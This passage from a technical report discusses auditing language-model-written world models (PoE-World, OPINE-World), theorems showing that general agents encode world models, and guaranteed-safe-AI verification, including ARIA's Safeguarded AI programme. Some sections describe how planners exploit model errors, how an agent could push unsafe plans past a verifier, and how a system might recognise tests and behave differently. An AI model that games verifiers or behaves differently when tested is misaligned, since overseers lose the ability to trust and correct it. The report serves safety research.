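| OPINE-World | one deterministic program, with counts and notes | which effects are untested or mixed | it is absent until a failed prediction or a mixed count prompts a rewrite |

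PoE-World's uniform predictions show an auditor where the world model has no rule. But PoE-World makes them only when none of its programs predicts the attribute. If the language model has proposed a wrong rule for the same situation, that rule gives a confident prediction instead. The programs' weights, like the output of a single neural network, also don't show how much evidence supports them.

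The agent with 20 theories is the only one of the four that can state a probability for a rule, though a coarse one. Even if its theories were independent draws from the exact posterior, a rule with a probability of 5% would be missing from all 20 36% of the time. The fixed procedure could bring the rule back later if the game language can express it, but the search cannot add new kinds of rules to that language.

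POMDP Coder has a similar limit because people define its state in advance and the prompt forbids the language model from creating new classes. If the state for the bridge had no way to represent a broken alarm, the language model could not add one.

OPINE-World can invent new properties, but it plans with only one program at a time. In one game, its notes first described a gate that stays open once a plate has triggered it. The second and third levels also fitted a gate that switches between open and closed with each press, because the player had never pressed a plate twice in the way that would distinguish the two explanations. A double press in the fifth level distinguished them. A posterior would have given both explanations some probability from the start, but the program contained only one.

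### What an audit would find

PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's model has fewer than 100, but it lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. The shorter program is easier to read mainly because it leaves out so much. If part of one Atari game takes 4,000 lines, the argument from scale is fairly strong for anything larger.

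However, it is easier to read only the relevant parts here than in a single large program, where any line might affect the result. For example, the player's vertical speed depends only on the programs that set it and on the constraints.

The weights are harder to interpret, and an auditor should not read one as the probability that a rule is true. In an example that the researchers give to GPT-4o, the player is touching both a ladder and an unknown object when its speed changes, and the suggested reasons include both. Suppose the two objects always appear together in the record. Two programs, one for each object and each with a weight of 0.5, then predict the record exactly as well as a single program with a weight of 1. Using the earlier numbers, the predicted speed change has a probability of 0.90 when both objects are present. In a new level with only the ladder, that probability falls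 to 0.60, even if the ladder was the true cause.

The software could also delete a rule because it has duplicates. If GPT-4o had written the same rule 200 times, each copy might have a weight of only 0.005, and the software would delete them all. The software also fits the weights without the constraints, so they are the best weights for a slightly different model from the one the agent uses to plan.

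The names in PoE-World are trustworthy mostly because of human work. A tool called OCAtari reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, and the researchers tested only two games because they had to correct its output by hand for each one. They also wrote the function that decides whether two objects are touching. A robot with a camera would need neural perception instead, and the names might then acquire the wrong meanings. In POMDP Coder, people design the state, and the agent finds out the true states after each episode. This was easy in the search for the apple, because only the apple's position varied, but it would be difficult for most tasks outside a simulator.

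In OPINE-World, the names are the language model's interpretations. The notes identify the gate by a string of random letters, and the model calls it a gate because of how it moves. An auditor would have to test that label like any other.

Comments need the same care, and they influence more than the human reader. Courtis and colleagues studied one game in detail, giving the language model the same 757 recorded actions in every run. They then tested the resulting programs on 100,000 new steps:

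| Condition | Steps predicted exactly | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.9% | 1,004 |
| One large function for all effects | 73.2% | 915 |
| No table of counts | 71.6% | 949 |
| No notes or comments | 66.9% | 709 |
| Separate rules for each object type | 64.4% | 1,107 |

These are averages over five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. Still, the notes and comments seem to help the language model with later revisions, so a false comment could mislead both the model and the auditor. The notes also record rejected explanations and the evidence against them, as with the gate, which could help an auditor understand why a rule is there.

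The software accepts a program only if it agrees with the recorded steps, but the table also shows that even the full system's programs were wrong about 16% of new steps. An auditor who reran a program on the agent's own history would not find these errors.

An audit would also go out of date quickly. When a new level introduced new mechanics, the language model changed an average of 108 lines, about a quarter of the program. When the researchers instead altered one existing mechanic, how sliding doors move, the full system changed only about 5 lines on average, compared with 314 when all effects had to be in one function.

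Courtis and colleagues check the generated code in several ways. The software rejects programs that refer to the file of recorded answers. Periodically, a second instance of Claude Opus 4.8 reviews code that has passed the replay test, looking for missing interactions, unsupported generalisations and constants that fit only one layout. The paper doesn't report how many errors this reviewer finds or misses, and it may miss the same errors as the instance that wrote the code because both use the same language model. The researchers also measured the complexity of the programs and read some of the source code. They found that one program met the requirement for separate object rules but gave several object types a rule that does nothing.

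None of the four papers tests whether an outsider can find the errors in a generated model. A simple test would plant known mistakes in the code, such as a wrong probability or a misleading name, and count how many of them readers catch. The closest result comes from Colas and colleagues, whose agent turned its most probable theory into written advice for 40 people. Those people learned the games significantly faster than people without advice, so the theories could be put into words and were accurate enough to help. But the players read the advice rather than the program, and they were trying to win, not find mistakes.

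## What an inspected model tells us about the agent that uses it

How much auditing a model reveals about an agent's behaviour depends on how developers have connected the agent to the model. PoE-World chooses its moves by running its program, so an auditor who finds a mistake in the program has probably found a cause of bad play. Other agents are less closely tied to their models. A robot that only displays its model's answers, for example, fails the fifth condition, that the agent uses the uncertainty.

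### Planners, trained policies and checked agents

A planner runs the model each time it chooses an action and picks the one with the best predicted result, as PoE-World and POMDP Coder do. A trained policy is a neural network that learned by acting inside the model. Dreamer's policy, for example, takes the model's current latent state as an input but doesn't run the model forward to compare actions. A checked agent can be any system that proposes actions, with separate software using a model to block the unsafe ones, as in the guardrail planned for Scientist AI.

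An auditor can tell these designs apart by editing the model. Suppose the alarm has sounded, and the auditor lowers the program's prior probability of ice from 0.2 to 0.1. The predicted chance of a slip drops from 0.21 to 0.16, below the owner's limit of 0.2.

| Design | Effect of the edit | What an audit of the model establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | the robot crosses | what the robot will do, if the planner computes correctly |
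| Trained policy | none until someone retrains the network | what training rewarded |
| Checked agent | the check now permits crossing, and the agent may or may not cross | which actions the check will block |

The audit reveals most about a planner. The robot at the bridge hears either an alarm or silence, so an auditor can list everything it will do. It will go round after an alarm and cross after silence. Nobody could write such a list for a large model, but an auditor can still give the planner a single case and trace its choice. The auditor also has to inspect the objective the planner minimises and the inference it relies on. The overconfident guide for the two parcels, for example, would mislead a planner even though the model is right.

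Training may not reliably correct a policy's bad behaviour if that behaviour earns only slightly less reward than good behaviour. If the walk round carries a penalty of 1 and a fall a penalty of 5, a policy in the bridge program that goes round after every alarm has an average penalty of 0.326 a night, compared with 0.340 for one that ignores the alarm and always crosses. A network learning by trial and error would need roughly 5,700 simulated nights with an alarm to learn with any confidence that crossing after an alarm is the worse choice. With less training it might well ignore the alarm, and the auditor would have to test the network itself to find out.

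A check limits what an agent does but doesn't predict it. An auditor knows that a checked robot won't cross the bridge after an alarm, but not whether it will ever cross. The check also applies only to what the model represents. Suppose the robot could clear its path by pushing a salt bin into the road. The bridge program has no variable for the road, so the check wouldn't prevent this.

### How a planner finds a model's mistakes

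The more plans a planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about it. Suppose every route to a customer has a true slip risk of 0.2. The model's estimates are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the planner takes the route with the lowest estimate.

| Routes compared | Average predicted risk on the chosen route | True risk |
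|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

An auditor who tested routes at random would find the estimates correct on average, so the test has to use the routes the planner chooses. Some models also have larger faults that a planner can exploit. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map, and a planner that searches such a program can choose a plan that depends on flying.

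Explicit uncertainty can keep the planner from underestimating risk. Suppose the true risks also vary between routes, with a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.2. Bayes' rule then puts the expected risk of each route halfway between its estimate and 0.2. Among 100 routes, the lowest estimate is about 0.02 on average. The posterior mean for that route is 0.11, which is also its true risk on average. This agreement holds however many routes the planner compares, provided the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right.

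The same reasoning makes a planner less likely to choose routes through places with few observations. If the robot has crossed a frozen pond twice without slipping, a model that records only frequencies gives the pond a slip risk of 0, and the planner sends the robot across. With the Beta(3, 7) prior, the risk after two safe crossings is 3/12, or 0.25, and the planner looks for another route. In robot-arm trials by Hu and colleagues, sampling several values of each physical property led to fewer failures than using only the averages, which gives this approach some experimental support.

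A planner can also use the worst case instead of the average. On the unfamiliar metal bridge, a planner that used only the most optimistic of the five networks would cross, while one that used either the average or the highest rate would go round. Neither averaging nor taking the worst case helps with an error that all the candidates share. If every candidate program lets the player fly, all of them predict that the flight will succeed.

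### The model inside a trained policy

A trained policy may also contain a model that nobody has inspected. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that sufficiently general agents must encode one. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
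- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions, and always responds in the same way to the same history and goal.
- The agent accepts goals made of up to n subgoals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by giving the agent choices. Suppose the true slip rate on ice is 0.3 and the agent is perfect, so δ is 0. An auditor can recover the rate as follows:

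1. Set a goal with two ways to succeed. The robot can raise its left arm and then slip at most 30 times in 100 icy crossings, or raise its right arm and then slip more than 30 times.
2. See which arm it raises. At most 30 slips has a probability of 0.55, so it raises the left.
3. Repeat with other limits. At most 29 slips has a probability of 0.46, so with a limit of 29 it raises the right.
4. Divide the limit at which the choice switches by the number of crossings. Here that gives 30/100, or 0.3.

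The auditor needs only the agent's choices and never looks inside the network. For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the slip rate of 0.3, the limits are:

| Longest goal, in subgoals | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that often fails at long goals must therefore encode a fairly accurate model, as long as it does reasonably well compared with the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee an accurate model, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

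The bound allows the largest relative errors for rare events, where an overseer would most want accuracy. For an event with probability 0.001, with 101 subgoals and a δ of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0047. The agent's choices could therefore imply that the event never happens, or that it is more than five times as likely as it really is. Richens and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent whose goals concern only the next step need not encode any transition probabilities.

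### Randomness and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin between the left and right arms already achieves at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. For goals with 2m + 1 subgoals, the error is at most

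√( 2p(1 − p)L ÷ m ) + 2L ÷ 3m + 1 ÷ m

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ). With 201 subgoals, a δ of 0.1 and a slip rate of 0.3, this gives 0.074, while the original bound for agents without randomness gives 0.048.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. A perfect agent asked to achieve either one slip or three safe crossings in a row will choose the safe crossings, because 0.7³ is more than 0.3. If the alternative is four safe crossings, it will choose the slip. These two choices alone show that the slip rate is between 0.28 and 0.32.

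The same bound holds when the agent can't see the full state, but the goals still refer to the true state, so a slip counts whether or not the robot notices it. After the first action, moving at random is one of the best ways to achieve these goals, and the agent may succeed without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal for goals about its own observations without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

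*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) starts from bets about future observations. A plain bet on whether the robot will slip shows only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, and Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets can leave the probabilities undetermined. An auditor can learn more by letting the agent choose between betting on a slip and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the auditor tries ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that gives a slip a probability of 0.21 prefers the bet to only the first two lotteries, so the auditor estimates the probability as 2/10.

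With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the choices fall short of the best by 1% on average, this limit rises to 0.15. Nayebi's results also require good performance only on average, while the other two theorems require it on every goal. Another theorem shows that an agent that bets well must remember whatever distinctions the bets depend on, though it can forget any that no bet tests.

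Even if we knew exactly how the agent would make these bets, we could not tell what it believes about ice. The two versions of the bridge program gave different probabilities of ice after an alarm, 0.69 and 0.38, but they make the same predictions about every alarm and slip, so an agent would make the same bets with either.

### What follows for an audit

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their method recovers the environment's true probabilities, up to the error bound, rather than the agent's own view of them. It can recover the agent's view if we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy trained for a single delivery route, because such a policy doesn't accept a wide range of goals.

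For a general agent, though, this is a serious problem for audits. Suppose a network practises in a program with a slip rate of 0.3, then continues to learn on a real bridge where the rate is 0.5. It may come to act as if the rate were 0.5 while the program still has 0.3. An auditor who reads only the program would then be reading a model that no longer describes the agent. The network may behave better or worse than the audit predicts, and the auditor couldn't tell which from the program.

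The auditor could use the either-or goals to test for such a difference. If the agent's choices imply 0.5, the policy does not match the inspected program. If they imply 0.3, the policy matches the program on that one transition, but only assuming that the agent is competent at these goals and behaves in a test as it does in its ordinary work.

The recovered model also leaves out how sure the agent is. A robot with the Beta(3, 7) prior would switch arms at about 29 slips in 100, and one with a Beta(300, 700) prior would switch at about 30. Nayebi's lotteries could distinguish the two. Each robot would choose between a bet on ten icy crossings without a slip and a lottery with a 0.05 chance of winning. The less certain robot takes the bet because it gives ten safe crossings a probability of 0.087. The more certain robot gives them a probability of 0.029 and takes the lottery.

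### Guaranteed safe AI

Richens and colleagues hope that overseers can use models extracted from capable agents to check those agents' plans. Checking an agent against a model is central to guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues define by three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. This evidence can be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

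In the bridge example, the program is the world model, and the specification might be that no crossing may have a slip risk above 0.2. The verifier adds up the cases with and without ice, then allows a crossing after silence, when the risk is 0.018, and blocks one after an alarm, when it is 0.21. This check works however the robot chose the action, even if the robot is a neural network that nobody understands. But safety depends on the right specification. This one lets the robot cross on every silent night, and over 100 nights its chance of slipping at least once is about 0.74. An owner who cares about the whole winter needs a specification that limits the total risk over that period.

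Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if developers succeeded in building them. The examples below were written for this report.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | a policy trained only on real crossings |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | Dreamer's world model |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that experts wrote | a network that approximates a posterior over causal programs |
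| 3 | one or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | the bridge program, once experts have checked its variables and numbers |
| 4 | models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | a model of the robot's wheels derived from mechanics |
| 5 | none, because the specification holds in every possible world | a limit on the speed the software can request |

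Programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. One system can also mix levels, with strong models of its sensors and weaker models of people.

Specifications and verifiers have their own scales. A level 4 specification uses formal logic but lets neural networks decide when a human concept such as "pedestrian" applies, so reasoning shortcuts in those networks could undermine a proof. Verifiers range from level 0, which provides no guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. This excludes all methods that only look for failures, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

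Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its precautions within a day of release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently. They compare the situation with civil engineering, where by their figures about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory later helped cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

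### How strong a guarantee would be

A guarantee proved about a model may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. If the model errs with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps. The true probability may be higher, because many errors in a model would do no harm. But raising the lower bound to 0.99 over the same 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000, and demonstrating that by testing takes about 300,000 steps without an error.

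Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. Over 100 steps, the guarantee holds with probability at least 0.90. Over ten such periods in a row, this lower bound is again 0.37, so shorter periods help only if someone finds and corrects the model's errors between them.

The verifier's error rate must also hold for the plans the agent will propose. If the verifier wrongly passes one unsafe plan in 1,000, an agent that keeps submitting different unsafe plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 attempts. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it, and conclude that specifications may need to be very accurate.

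### Objections and replies

People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general AI. They suggest avoiding the need for such a model by requiring safety under a whole set of possible behaviours, but this can easily make the verifier too conservative. If the set includes a pedestrian who jumps in front of a robot at the last moment, the verifier may never allow the robot to move.

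One objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. A reply is that the most worrying AI systems would carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if a system can do that, accurate world models must be possible. The general agents theorem gives this reply some support, although it assumes an environment far simpler than the real world. But it doesn't follow that people could read such a model, and a model hidden in the dangerous system's own policy is a poor basis for checking that system.

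An alternative is to extract a readable policy from the agent and prove that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think a readable world model may be easier to build, because the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. They call this an empirical question, and the answer could differ between domains. Chess is probably a favorable example, since its rules can be written down completely and exactly, which is not possible for a street.

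They also recommend monitoring the world model while the agent acts. The monitor could run predictive checks on recent crossings and stop the agent from using a model that fails them, though this helps less if the model's first error is disastrous. Switching the agent off isn't always safe, for instance in a moving car, so the system also needs a simple backup controller that can bring it to a safe state.

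### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Among the sources considered here, the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's first thesis. ARIA (2024) described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in an application such as balancing an electricity grid. The gatekeeper was meant to provide guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA planned a proof of concept in one domain by the end of the programme.

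ARIA had also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. It later dropped this plan and moved the money to tooling. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the speed of progress in frontier AI as the reason. ARIA expected more benefit from better mathematical tools, which the next generation of general AI systems could use, than from specialised AI of its own.

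According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to applications in cybersecurity. The first plan had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme has £59 million in funding and is due to end in late 2027.

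Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because world models are difficult to get right, and code, which is already a formal object, can be modelled much more accurately than a street. Ammann points to an American defence project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would support the methods for proof and checking, but would be weaker evidence that anyone can model people or weather well enough.

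The 2026 thesis calls for a common mathematical language that can express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A verifier could then check whether a plan is safe at every slip rate in a range, instead of at a single rate.

Ammann argues that once machines can produce and check long proofs, people should concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because trust in the result depends on them. The programme's aims include tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the bridge program, for example, such a tool should reveal that there is no variable for a broken alarm.

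Neural certificates are meant for systems too complex for a conventional proof. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence guarantees some property, and it is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a robot starts half a metre from the centre line of a bridge that is two metres wide, and its steering halves this distance at every step. The distance is the certificate. It always shrinks, so the robot never reaches the edge, and we can check this with one line of algebra instead of simulating every path. In a complex system, a neural network learns a suitable function, and a small, trusted program checks it.

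The certificate is still reliable only if the model is accurate. If ice makes the steering overcorrect, so that the distance grows by 10% at each step, the robot goes over the edge at the eighth step, even though the algebra was correct for the model.

Results so far are mostly theoretical. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Staton on probability and one by Rosas on world models. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. The 2026 thesis still describes this definition as an aim. Ammann cites an April 2026 paper by two of the project leaders, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, on combining certificates for the parts of a system. ARIA also funded Cifuentes's theorem, which is not among the listed projects.

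The most practical work ARIA describes is on pharmaceutical supply chains. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is working with companies to test AI tools. ARIA gives no measurements of how well these models predict real supply chains, and the 2026 thesis reports no working gatekeeper.
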